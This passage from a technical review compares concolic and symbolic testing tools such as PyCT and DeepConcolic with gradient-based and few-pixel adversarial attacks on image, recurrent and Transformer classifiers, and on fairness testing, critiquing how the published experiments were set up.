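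The survey concludes that a "relatively shallow representation" of the network's behaviour limits the effectiveness of concolic testing. It attributes this to networks' lack of explicit control flow, which it says makes the symbolic encoding ambiguous. That explanation seems wrong for ReLU networks, because they can be translated exactly into if-else branches. The shallow part is the goal that DeepConcolic gives the solver, which is usually the state of one neuron or of a pair.

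The other limit named in the survey is scale. Sun and colleagues added a gradient-based search for networks too large for linear programming. By 2021, DeepConcolic offered gradient analysis and fuzzing (repeated mutation of existing inputs) alongside its concolic methods.

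## Experiments that search execution paths for a changed label

*Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) extended PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, to neural networks. PyCT negates the branches it has recorded to reach new execution paths, and stops as soon as the network's label changes. Like DeepConcolic, it leaves the original path, but it has no coverage goal.

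### How PyCT searches

PyCT needs the network as a plain Python program, an input, and a choice of features to make symbolic. It then works as follows:

1. Pair the value of each chosen feature with a symbolic expression. A pixel of 0.3 becomes (0.3, X).
2. Run the program and update both halves of every pair. Doubling the pixel and adding 1, for example, gives (1.6, 2X + 1).
3. At each if statement that depends on X, take the branch that the concrete value dictates and record its condition.
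4. For each recorded condition, write a formula that keeps all the earlier conditions on the path (the prefix) and negates this one. Add the formula to a queue.
5. Pass a formula from the queue to the constraint solver. If it has no solution, try the next one.
6. If it has a solution, run the network on the new input. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new input.

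The search also ends when the queue is empty or time runs out. Because step 6 runs the network itself, every label change that PyCT reports is real.

Suppose PyCT starts from the input x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.3 in the two-input network from the discussion of proofs, with x2 made symbolic as X2. The first unit's total does not contain X2, so PyCT records nothing there. The second unit is off, so PyCT records X2 ≤ 0.5 and queries the solver for a value above 0.5. The solver can return any value that meets this condition, for example 0.51. That value switches the unit on but raises score B only from 0.2 to 0.23, far below A's 0.6, so the label is still A and the search must continue.

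PyCT's next step depends on how the program ends. If the program only returns the two scores, the run on 0.51 contains no new branch, so the queue is empty and PyCT stops, even though every x2 above 0.633 is an attack. If the program instead chooses the label with an if statement, the run on 0.51 records a second condition, 3·X2 − 1.3 ≤ 0.6. Negating that condition gives X2 > 0.633, so the solver's next answer flips the label.

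In Yu and colleagues' worked example, the final layer has no branches, so the search uses the label only to decide when to stop, and the formulas don't include it. A larger network has many other branches to negate, and one of the resulting inputs may change the label by chance. Adding DeepCheck's label condition to each new path would be more reliable, because on a piecewise-linear network it would determine whether the path contains an attack.

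An empty queue is not a proof of robustness. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) uses PyCT to look for unfair decisions, and claims a proof only when the formulas are exact and the search has ruled out counterexamples on every path.

### Smooth functions

PyCT also accepts networks that are not piecewise linear. Recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry a state between steps, commonly use the smooth functions tanh and sigmoid. This includes LSTMs, which add gates to control what the state keeps. Tanh and sigmoid contain exponentials, which PyCT cannot pass to its solver as symbolic expressions.

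Yu and colleagues work around this in two ways. One is in their code for tanh, which tests whether the argument is 0, at least 3, or at most −3, and then computes the same formula in every case. The tests don't affect the output, but they give PyCT extra conditions to negate, so that the solver proposes inputs that put tanh at zero or near one of its extremes.

In the paper's example, a symbolic input X starts at −0.8, and a neuron's total is 1.028 + 0.1X. Setting the total to 0 gives X = −10.28. Changing the input to this value lowers the probability of the original label from 68% to 55%, which is not enough to change the label, so the search continues.

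In the second workaround, the code computes the exponential e^z as an ordinary number and drops the symbolic expression. Just before doing so, for z between 0 and 1, it asserts that 1 + z < e^z < 1 + 2z. This is always true in that range, but PyCT records the condition with e^z already replaced by a number. When z is 0.948, e^z is 2.5805, and the recorded condition 1 + z < 2.5805 < 1 + 2z holds only for z between about 0.79 and 1.58. Negating the condition gives the solver one more target, a z outside this interval.

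After that point, branches no longer depend on X through the exponential. *ConcoLixir* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary Python programs, where some function calls replace a symbolic expression with its concrete value, so later branches that use the value give the solver no constraints to solve.

In a recurrent network, the whole state passes through tanh at every step, so PyCT stops tracking a pixel after the first step that reads it. Consistent with this, runs of a 32-unit recurrent network with one symbolic pixel produced 284 formulas on average, about nine per unit. Tracking the pixel through many later steps would have produced far more.

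### Results on small networks

Yu and colleagues attacked the first 100 MNIST test images on four small networks. They began with one symbolic pixel per image, then retried the failures with 4, 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the cumulative percentage of images whose label PyCT changed:

| Network | Parameters | 1 pixel | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller convolutional | 678 | 4% | 10% | 25% | 33% | 53% |
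| Larger convolutional | 2,418 | 1% | 8% | 18% | 46% | 73% |
| Recurrent | 2,282 | 1% | 9% | 27% | 45% | 62% |
| LSTM | 3,050 | 1% | 11% | 28% | 44% | 60% |

PyCT's one-pixel success rate is much lower than DeepCheck's ten out of ten images, partly because DeepCheck tried all 784 pixels and PyCT tried only one. DeepCheck's network was probably also easier to attack, since the pixel ranked highest by coi was attackable in four of the ten images.

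Success with 32 pixels is less impressive because 32 is about a fifth of the inked pixels in a typical digit. Changing that many influential pixels, with no limit on the size of each change, could alter the digit itself.

The same doubt applies to a fifth network, an LSTM that reads 20 days of Microsoft share prices. It should answer "sell" after three rises in a row, "buy" after three falls and otherwise "do nothing". Changing one number was enough to change its answer for 83% of 502 test cases, and changing up to four was enough for 97%. Some of these label changes are probably not mistakes, because altering one price can break a run of three rises and so change the correct answer.

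### Choosing the pixels and ordering the formulas

Yu and colleagues used SHAP, an attribution method from game theory, to choose which pixels PyCT would treat as symbolic. A feature's SHAP value is the effect on the output of adding it to a group of other features, averaged over all possible groups. Features outside the group take values from a set of reference inputs. An image has too many groups to try them all, so they used DeepSHAP, an approximation for neural networks. They chose the pixels that most strongly supported the original label.

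They also compared two orders for solving the formulas. A queue takes the oldest formula first, which favours branches in the early layers and keeps the formulas short. A stack takes the newest first, so it starts with the deepest branches and their long prefixes. The next table gives the success rates with up to 32 pixels, or up to eight numbers for the share prices:

| Network | SHAP choice, queue | Random choice, queue | SHAP choice, stack |
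|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller convolutional | 53% | 6% | 87% |
| Larger convolutional | 73% | 3% | 59% |
| Recurrent | 62% | 12% | 9% |
| LSTM | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Share prices | 97% | 61% | 87% |

The choice of pixels clearly matters a great deal, but SHAP may not be the best way to choose them. Random selection is a weak comparison, because a random set of 32 pixels contains only about six inked ones. A score that takes little compute, such as coi, might have done as well.

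The best order depends on the network. Yu and colleagues recommend the stack for convolutional networks when the success rate matters most, but it succeeded more often than the queue only on the smaller one. They suspect that it would eventually have overtaken the queue on the larger one too, since its success rate was still rising when time ran out. The queue's successful attacks were faster on all five networks.

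### PyCT against DeepConcolic

Yu and colleagues also ran PyCT and DeepConcolic on the two convolutional networks with the same 1,000 MNIST images. PyCT changed the label of 71.1% of the images on the smaller network and 18.0% on the larger one, compared with 7.2% and 1.1% for DeepConcolic. DeepConcolic's successful attacks took 5 and 30 seconds on average, and PyCT's took 317 and 526 seconds at the 32-pixel stage.

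The tools had different time limits and different constraints on how they could change an image. DeepConcolic had ten minutes per image, while PyCT had ten minutes for each of the five pixel counts. DeepConcolic used the L-infinity distance, so it could change every pixel but searched for the smallest possible change. PyCT could change only a few pixels, but by much more. When PyCT could change at most four pixels, its rate on the smaller network was only 3.5%, about half of DeepConcolic's.

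In *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, Hong, Yu and colleagues report a later comparison on a network of the same design, in which DeepConcolic also used the L0 distance. With L0, it changed the label of 94 out of 100 images, in 38 seconds on average. With the L-infinity distance, it changed the label of one out of 100. PyCT changed the label of 39 out of 99 images by altering up to eight pixels. DeepConcolic's L0 images were heavily altered, and Sun and colleagues had allowed it to alter up to 100 pixels in their own tests. Which tool looks better therefore depends on the distance measure and the limit, and neither comparison gave both tools the same limit.

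### The film-review network

None of PyCT's attacks succeeded on the largest network in the 2024 study, an LSTM with 53,301 parameters that classifies film reviews. Its input is 500 words, each represented by 32 numbers. When no attack succeeded within an hour, Yu and colleagues gave PyCT 12 hours on each of seven reviews, but those attacks failed too.

With one symbolic number, a single run of the network took about 15 minutes on average. With ten, it took 20,798 seconds, almost six hours, and one review did not finish even one run. With 100 or more, no run finished at all. (The researchers count three runs for each of the six other reviews with ten symbolic numbers. Three runs of that length would take more than 17 hours, so either the count or the average must be wrong.)

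Most of the 12 hours must have gone into running the network in plain Python and building the expressions, rather than solving formulas. The solver needed about four seconds per formula in the one-hour attacks, and with ten symbolic numbers it handled only about a hundred formulas per review.

### Attention in plain Python

A Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, splits its input into pieces called tokens and combines them through attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It scores one token against another by multiplying the first token's query with the second's key entry by entry and adding up the products. Softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values.

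Attention is harder for a solver to handle than a ReLU layer because a symbolic pixel can appear in both a query and a key, so the scores can contain its square, and because softmax contains exponentials. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewrote attention with Python lists, loops and if statements so that PyCT could trace it. They added experiments in a June 2026 revision.

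Their worked example has two tokens. The first is a symbolic number v, currently 2, and the second is fixed at 1. Leaving out a constant factor of 1/√2, the scores are:

| | Score with first token | Score with second token |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 3(v + 1)² = 27 | 6(v + 1) = 18 |
| Second token | 6(v + 1) = 18 | 12 |

Before taking exponentials, the code finds the largest score in each row and subtracts it to prevent overflow. The if statement in the loop that finds the maximum produces most of the branches in an attention layer. In the second row, 12 is less than 6(v + 1). Reversing this comparison gives 12 > 6(v + 1), or v < 1. The solver may return −3, which changes the toy network's label from 9 to 8.

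PyCT then computes the exponentials as ordinary numbers. When v is 2, the first token gives a weight of 0.998 to its own value and 0.002 to the other token's. The first entry of its output becomes 0.998v + 1.002, and PyCT uses this expression in all later conditions on the path. The expression is accurate only near v = 2. At v = 0 it gives 1.002, but the true output is about 1.89, because most of the weight has shifted to the second token.

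Hong and colleagues call this an under-approximation, meaning that PyCT explores only some of the possible branches and may miss label changes. The formulas can also let the solver return an input that does not take the intended branch. Running the network on each new input prevents false reports, but it does not find the label changes that PyCT missed.

These branches are also less informative than those in a ReLU network, where crossing one leads to a different linear region. Subtracting the maximum doesn't change the softmax weights, so crossing one of these branches shows only that a different token now has the top score. Like the extra tests in tanh, they are useful mainly as a source of varied inputs.

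### The one-pixel attack

The Transformer study compares PyCT with an attack that uses no formulas. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* introduced a search for a single damaging pixel by differential evolution, a general optimisation method loosely modelled on natural selection. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search proceeds in four steps:

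1. Create 400 random candidates.
2. For each candidate, make a child by choosing three candidates r1, r2 and r3 at random and computing r1 + 0.5·(r2 − r3). (The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets, but the standard method uses the difference.)
3. Run the network on the image with the child's change. The child replaces its parent if it does better, for instance by lowering the probability of the correct label further.
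4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times.

This black-box attack succeeded on 22.6% to 35.2% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. When the test used a noisier version of the dataset and included misclassified images, the attack succeeded on 64% to 73% of images, and random one-pixel changes succeeded on 16% to 50%.

### PyCT against differential evolution

Hong and colleagues ran both methods on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images and five networks, with 900 seconds per image. ResNet18 and VGG16 are well-known convolutional networks. The last two columns give the number of images, out of 100, whose label each method changed:

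| Network | Parameters | Differential evolution | PyCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 |
| Transformer, two layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 |
| Transformer, eight blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21 | 85 |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33 | 75 |

PyCT changed the label in 300 of 500 cases (60%) and differential evolution in 75 (15%). PyCT alone succeeded in 236 cases, and differential evolution alone in 11. The cases are not independent, because the five networks share the same 100 images, but the gap is still too large to be explained by chance. The study also shows that concolic testing can run on networks with millions of parameters, at least when only one number is symbolic.

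The two methods may not have had the same freedom to change the image. PyCT made one input coordinate symbolic, which is one colour channel of one pixel. Hong and colleagues describe the baseline only as optimising a "perturbation vector with low dimension". If that vector held the original five numbers, the baseline could change all three channels and place the pixel anywhere.

That difference would give differential evolution every valid change available to PyCT, so PyCT's lead could not come from having more possible attacks. In its 236 extra failures, differential evolution would have missed an attack that exists. But having more pixels to choose from also makes the search harder. Differential evolution had to find the right pixel among 1,024 from the network's outputs alone, while PyCT received its coordinate from SHAP, which uses the network's internals.

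The time limit favoured PyCT. Hong and colleagues did not log the time SHAP took, so PyCT's reported times exclude it. The baseline made little progress towards the end of the 900 seconds, which they attribute to the search stagnating or using up its allotted queries. Restarting the search with new random candidates would have made better use of the remaining time.

Both methods also attacked images that the network had already misclassified, and any change of label counted as a success, even a change to the correct one. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counts only attacks on correctly classified images. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they measured label changes rather than robustness on correctly classified images. The same rule applied to both methods, so it does not obviously favour either. However, the 60% is not comparable with the 22.6% to 35.2% in the original one-pixel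 study.

### What the solver adds

When only one coordinate is symbolic, PyCT searches along a line. CIFAR-10 stores each colour channel in 256 levels, so running the network on all 256 values of that coordinate would find every label change that altering it could produce in a real image file. This would probably take seconds on an ordinary implementation of the network, and it is the obvious baseline for judging whether the symbolic formulas are worth the computation they require.

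Hong and colleagues ran a weaker version of this test. They assigned random values to one SHAP-chosen pixel in the two-layer Transformer's input, which changed the label in 1% to 5% of the tests. They conclude that the choice of pixel alone does not explain PyCT's success. That holds for a single guess, but if each test tried only one value, the result does not show how often 256 tries would change the label.

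The exhaustive test would also check PyCT's surprising result of changing ResNet18's label for 85 out of 100 images by altering one colour value. The original one-pixel attack could choose any pixel and alter all three of its colour values, yet its success rate on correctly classified images never exceeded 35.2%. The networks and images differ, but the gap is wide enough to justify confirming that all of PyCT's values lie in the valid range.

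### Whether SHAP improves the order

The Transformer study also uses SHAP to decide which formula to solve first. Each branch receives the score

(1 − α)·log₁₀(|s| + 10⁻¹²) − α·log₁₀(L + 1)

Here s is the SHAP value of the neurons connected with the branch, and L is the length of the path so far. PyCT solves the formula with the highest score first. The score depends only on the SHAP value when α = 0 and only on length when α = 1, in which case PyCT starts with the shortest path.

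Hong and colleagues tested several values of α on the two-layer Transformer, with 1,800 seconds per image, and compared the mixed ranking with a plain queue:

| Order | Labels changed (of 100) | Median time | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 56 | 467.7 s | 746 |
| SHAP alone (α = 0) | 40 | 1,800.1 s | 1,029 |
| Mixed (α = 0.6) | 60 | 230.1 s | 285 |
| Length alone (α = 1) | 60 | 238.5 s | 258 |

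The mixed ranking raised success from 56 to 60 and halved the median time. Ranking by length alone also reached 60, with a median time only eight seconds longer than the mixed ranking's. Ranking by SHAP alone did worse than the queue because it often selected branches deep in the network whose long formulas were slow to solve. Hong and colleagues credit SHAP guidance with the mixed ranking's gains, but almost all the benefit on this network seems to come from preferring short paths, which requires no attribution.

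Earlier experiments had mixed results. In *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, Hong and colleagues ranked formulas by SHAP without the length term and tested small Transformers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On a one-layer Transformer, the ranking changed 67 labels out of 100 and the queue changed 65. On a two-layer Transformer, some formulas in the final layers exceeded a gigabyte, so the researchers tried two versions of the ranking, one that solved early layers first and one that skipped formulas that exceeded a time limit for building them. These versions changed eight and seven labels respectively, and the queue changed 11 out of 29.

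The strongest evidence for SHAP ranking comes from the small convolutional network in the DeepConcolic comparison. With up to eight pixels, PyCT changed 39 of 99 labels using the ranking and 15 using the queue. The formulas for this network are short, so it matters less that the ranking ignores their length.

The researchers also looked for neurons that these 39 successful attacks had in common. For each attack, they marked the neurons with the highest SHAP values, up to 20% of each layer. Of 4,430 neurons, 245 were marked in more than half of the attacks, which Hong and colleagues interpret as a shared decision logic behind the attacks. But some neurons may matter for most images, and repeating the count on ordinary images would show whether these 245 are specific to attacks.

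The most important missing comparison is with a gradient-based attack. PyCT uses every weight, while differential evolution uses only the network's outputs, so PyCT's lead may reflect its extra information as much as its symbolic formulas. A gradient-based attack would have had the same information as PyCT and been easy to add, since Hong and colleagues already compute gradients to rank the branches in networks with skip connections, such as ResNet18.

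## Direct comparisons with gradient-based attacks

A gradient-based attack takes a few lines of code, so a developer would normally try one before a symbolic tool. A solver is worth the extra effort only if it finds adversarial inputs that gradient-based attacks miss, or proves something that they cannot.

### Four standard attacks

The computation that attacks require is easiest to compare by counting passes through the network. A forward pass turns an input into scores. A backward pass then computes the gradient of one number, such as a score or a loss, with respect to all input features at once, and researchers often count it as two forward passes. The loss J grows as the network gives the correct label y a lower probability.

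The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature once, by the same amount ε, in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x, y))

Here ∇J is the gradient of the loss, and "sign" replaces each derivative with +1, −1 or 0. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass. No feature changes by more than ε, so ε limits the L-infinity distance.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

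x(k+1) = clip(x(k) + α·sign(∇J(x(k), y)))

After each step, "clip" keeps every feature within ε of its original value and inside the allowed range. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. PGD computes a new gradient at each step, so unlike FGSM it can change direction when the input enters another linear region.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to change few pixels. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every feature. For each feature, JSMA takes the derivative a of the target label's score and the derivative b of the sum of all the other scores. Among the features with a > 0 and b < 0, it picks the one with the largest a·|b| and increases it. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes JSMA as changing one or two pixels at a time until the label changes.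 In every round, computing the full Jacobian takes one forward pass and one backward pass per label, although two backward passes would be enough for a and b.

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change δ that makes a target label t win. It minimises

D(δ) + c·max(largest other score − score of t, 0)

where D measures the size of the change and the scores are those of the altered input. The second term is a soft version of the label condition in DeepCheck's query. It falls to zero once t has caught up with every other label, and from then on the optimiser only shrinks the change. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack has to try several values of it. Each step costs a forward and a backward pass, so one attack can easily take thousands. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient. For the L0 distance, Carlini and Wagner therefore run the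 version for straight-line distance, restore the changed pixel that matters least, and repeat until the attack fails.

### Where the gradient is zero

The two-input network from the discussion of proofs has scores A = ReLU(x1) and B = 3·ReLU(x2 − 0.5) + 0.2. At the original input, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.3, neither score has any gradient in x2. If only x2 may change, FGSM and PGD leave it at 0.3, and Carlini and Wagner's optimiser has no gradient to move it either, even though any x2 above 0.633 flips the label.

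If both inputs may change, the gradient points only towards a lower x1. With a limit of 0.3, FGSM produces x1 = 0.3, x2 = 0.3, where A still scores higher than B (0.3 to 0.2), although B would score higher at x1 = 0.3, x2 = 0.6. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeds, but it lowers x1 by 0.4, while the smallest change that alters the label has a Euclidean length of about 0.32. JSMA cannot start, because the derivative of score B is zero with respect to both inputs.

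PyCT solves this problem by having the solver cross the branch at x2 = 0.5, but random starts can also cross it and take less computation. People who use PGD often start it from a random point within the permitted distance. With a limit of 0.3, x2 then starts somewhere between 0 and 0.6, and one start in six lands above 0.5, where following the gradient leads to an attack. The probability that at least one of ten random starts succeeds is about 84%.

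In a real network, a pixel feeds many units, so its gradient is seldom exactly zero. A more common problem is that the gradient is correct at the original input but wrong a short distance away. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing a whole pixel to an extreme colour, with each of its three colour channels at its lowest or highest value. On nine public CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained to resist attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in the label's lead was between 0.10 and 0.28. On five ImageNet networks, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. The sign of the derivative was more useful than its size. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, the colour indicated by the signs was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

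The correlation is weak because a ReLU network is linear only within regions of its input space. The gradient predicts the effect of changing a pixel exactly until the change switches a unit on or off, and changing a pixel from one extreme to the other usually switches several. A symbolic tool could in principle compute the exact effect over the whole change, so it could improve on the gradient here.

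### DeepCheck and FGSM on one image

Gopinath and colleagues, who developed DeepCheck, compared it with a gradient-based attack only once. They ran FGSM on an image of a 3 that DeepCheck had made the network classify as an 8 by blackening one pixel. FGSM had to alter almost every pixel on the digit, and its adversarial example followed a very different path through the network.

This comparison is weak evidence for DeepCheck, partly because it uses only one image. In addition, FGSM changes every feature with a non-zero derivative by ε, even when changing a few would be enough, so it would alter many pixels on any network. FGSM limits only the size of each change, whereas DeepCheck limits only the number of changes. Blackening an inked pixel may well be the larger attack by L-infinity distance, but the paper reports neither ε nor the pixel's original value.

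JSMA or the L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack would have been a fairer comparison. Gopinath and colleagues describe both attacks in their review of related work but did not run them.

An even closer comparison is with a simple procedure that uses only gradients and ordinary runs of the network. As the discussion of attributions showed, the gradient gives the amount by which a pixel must change, on the original path, for another label's score to equal the original label's. Ten backward passes, one per score, give this amount for every pixel and label. A tester could then move each pixel just past the nearest such point in each direction and run the network, which takes at most 1,568 forward passes for an MNIST image. If a pixel has a same-path attack, this procedure is certain to find one, because the linear expression is exact on the path and the path covers an unbroken interval of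 pixel values. It would therefore have found an attack on every one of DeepCheck's 126 attackable pixels. The solver adds the negative answer, that no value of a pixel works on this path.

Gopinath and colleagues suggest two other benefits of keeping the path. An adversarial example that follows the same path as the original image could help with debugging, and retraining on more inputs that follow that path might be a more focused defence. They did not test either idea.

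### A search over pixels against JSMA and Carlini–Wagner

A much larger comparison used L0-TRE, a tool from the group that built DeepConcolic. L0-TRE first tries every pixel separately at a grid of values and records how far each can lower the network's confidence in the original label. It then applies the changes one at a time, most damaging first, until the label flips, and undoes any that weren't needed. If more computing time is available, it repeats the process with all pairs of pixels, then all triples.

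Ruan and colleagues used a grid spacing of 0.25 in another of their experiments. At that spacing, the first round uses about 3,100 altered copies of an MNIST image, which a graphics processor can handle as one batch.

Ruan and colleagues compared L0-TRE with JSMA, Carlini and Wagner's attack and three other tools on 1,000 test images, using one convolutional network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They stopped L0-TRE after the first round. On MNIST, it changed fewer pixels than JSMA and was 18 times as fast. It changed about as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's attack and was 100 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, it changed an average of 2.62 pixels, the fewest of any tool.

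Some of L0-TRE's speed comes from the hardware. Moving it from a CPU to a GPU made it 38 times as fast on MNIST, which is more than its speed advantage over JSMA. The pixel counts are the sounder result because they do not depend on hardware.

These results do not come from symbolic execution, because L0-TRE builds no path condition and calls no constraint solver. It needs only the network's outputs, so it is closer to the one-pixel attack by differential evolution than to DeepCheck. DeepConcolic adopted the same optimiser for its L0 mode, so the 94 labels out of 100 that it changed in the later comparison with PyCT also came from this search rather than from concolic testing.

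L0-TRE is also meant to give a lower bound on the number of pixels an attacker must change, which gradient-based attacks do not, but the argument for the bound has a gap. The tool checks only the set of pixels that lowers the original label's confidence the most. If the label does not change, the tool treats every other set of that size as safe too. This is valid with two labels but can fail with three. Suppose one change leaves confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the original label first, and another leaves 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first change lowers the original label's confidence further, but only the second changes the label.

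According to Ruan and colleagues, JSMA's developers tested whether 349 people could still recognise images after some pixels were changed. Nearly all of them could identify images with up to 5.61% of the pixels altered, which is 44 pixels in an MNIST digit. PyCT changes at most 32 pixels, which suggests that its attacks don't change the digit itself, though PyCT chose its pixels by a different method.

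### Fairness testing

Researchers have also used both approaches to look for discrimination. A discriminatory instance is an input whose label changes when only a protected attribute, such as age, race or gender, changes. The tester can freely choose the other attributes, so the input may describe a real or an invented person.

*White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ADF, a gradient-based tool for this. A longer version, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), explains ADF's two phases. The first phase starts from a real record and, among the records that differ from it only in protected attributes, finds the one for which the network's output differs most. ADF then computes the gradient at both records. If an attribute's derivative has the same sign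 in both, ADF moves that attribute by one unit in that direction in both records. It checks for discrimination and repeats the step up to ten times.

The second phase searches for more instances near those already found. Unlike the first phase, it favors attributes with small derivatives, because the two records already have different labels and the aim is to keep them different.

The rival method, symbolic generation, negates path conditions and solves for new inputs, as PyCT does. However, it first uses LIME to fit a decision tree to the network's behaviour, then explores the paths of that tree rather than those of the network. The method's developers had not released their code, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description.

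Both tools ran for 500 seconds on each of six tasks, using six-layer networks trained on census, bank-marketing and credit records. The success rate is the share of distinct generated inputs that were discriminatory:

| Data and protected attribute | Found by symbolic generation | Found by ADF | Success rate, symbolic | Success rate, ADF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 544 | 3,453 | 42.2% | 42.1% |
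| Census, race | 632 | 4,290 | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Census, gender | 280 | 4,164 | 18.9% | 18.1% |
| Bank, age | 842 | 3,587 | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| Credit, age | 1,574 | 3,923 | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Credit, gender | 926 | 4,091 | 28.9% | 27.8% |

ADF found between 2.5 and 15 times as many instances as symbolic generation. Zhang and colleagues also report a higher average success rate for ADF, 42.8% against 41.5%, but that lead comes from one task. Symbolic generation had a slightly higher success rate in the other five, so ADF's advantage in this test came from producing candidates much faster.

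Separate tests of the two phases favour ADF more clearly. From 5,200 starting records, its first phase found 3,365 discriminatory instances, and symbolic generation found 960. ADF could take up to ten steps from each record, and it is unclear whether symbolic generation had a similar allowance. In the second phase, with the same starting instances and 1,000 candidates for each, ADF found 32% more on average. (The 2020 abstract mentions 25 times as many instances, but that figure is for a comparison with AEQUITAS, a tool that searches largely at random.)

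The experiment is weak evidence about symbolic execution of the network itself. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the decision tree approximates a deep network poorly, and a solver that works on the wrong conditions will waste much of its computation.

PyCT uses conditions taken from the network itself. To test fairness, Huang and colleagues made the protected attribute symbolic and ran PyCT from up to 1,500 records on each of 25 networks. It found a discriminatory instance in 23 of them. Fairify, a verifier that also relies on constraints, found one in 19. PyCT alone succeeded on five networks, and Fairify alone on one. The comparison did not include a gradient-based tool.

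In another experiment, Huang and colleagues retrained a network with instances generated by ADF and by EIDIG, a faster relative of ADF, and searched the three retrained networks with PyFair. This extension of PyCT joins two copies of a network, gives them the same unprotected attributes but different protected ones, and looks for an input on which the copies disagree. It found a discriminatory instance in all three networks, after four to seven hours each.

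That shows that retraining had not removed the problem, but random sampling had already shown this. Huang and colleagues estimated each network's bias by changing the protected attributes of randomly drawn records, and in the retrained networks between 1.0% and 2.6% of the records changed label. At those rates, about 40 to 100 random records are enough to find an instance. Their better evidence for the solver comes from four bank-marketing networks on which this sampling measured a bias of zero. PyCT still found an instance in each, taking between half a minute and ten hours. Fairify also found one in each.

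PyFair can also prove that a network is fair, which no gradient search can do. Huang and colleagues tested this on five networks they had made fair by setting the weights from the protected attribute to zero. PyFair proved two of them fair within its 30-minute limit and reached no conclusion on the other three.

### Few-pixel gradient attacks since 2024

FGSM, JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack are each about a decade old, so a comparison today would have to include newer attacks designed for the L0 distance.

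Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed features with a smooth approximation. A change of size δ in one feature counts as δ²/(δ² + σ), with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.3 therefore counts as 0.99 of a feature and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and the total has a gradient. The attack then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the approximate count, divided by the number of features. The loss is the lead of the correct label, plus 1 for as long as that label wins.
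2. Scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, take a step against it, and bring the features back into their allowed range.
3. Cancel every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
4. Raise the threshold if the label has changed, and lower it if not.
5. Repeat 1,000 times and keep the successful attack with the fewest changes.

The whole attack costs 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's, it has no constant c to tune for each image.

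Cinà and colleagues tested it on 18 networks, nearly all of them trained to resist attacks. The table shows some of the results. "Values" are single colour values, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 and an ImageNet image usually about 150,000. "Easiest" and "hardest" refer to the four networks per dataset for which the main comparison gives results:

| Network | Label changed within 24 values | Within 50 values | Median values changed | Seconds per image |
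|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-DDN | 83.8% | 99.98% | 16 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, CNN-Trades | 98.0% | 100% | 9 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 76.5% | 95.4% | 11 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 38.6% | 73.0% | 32 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 without defence | 82.6% | 95.9% | 5 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, hardest | 50.7% | 65.1% | 23 | 5.7 |

With no limit on the number of values it could change, σ-zero changed every label on all of these networks. The rates slightly overstate its success. Cinà and colleagues used the complete MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and defined an image that the network already misclassifies as needing zero changes, so the network's ordinary mistakes appear to count as successes.

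With a fixed limit instead, σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 configurations. It did less well in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which uses more steps and a different unit, whole pixels. At that paper's limits for CIFAR-10, σ-zero and an older L0 version of PGD failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as sparse-AutoAttack, the current standard. Sparse-AutoAttack runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Sparse-PGD, which follows the gradient. The third, Sparse-RS, swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if the loss improves.

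Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS are combined because each sometimes fails badly. On two networks trained to withstand Sparse-PGD, that attack failed on 75% to 84% of the images, while Sparse-RS failed on only 35% to 61%. On an ImageNet network where the attacks could change at most 50 pixels, Sparse-RS failed on 40.3% of the images and Sparse-PGD on 30.5%.

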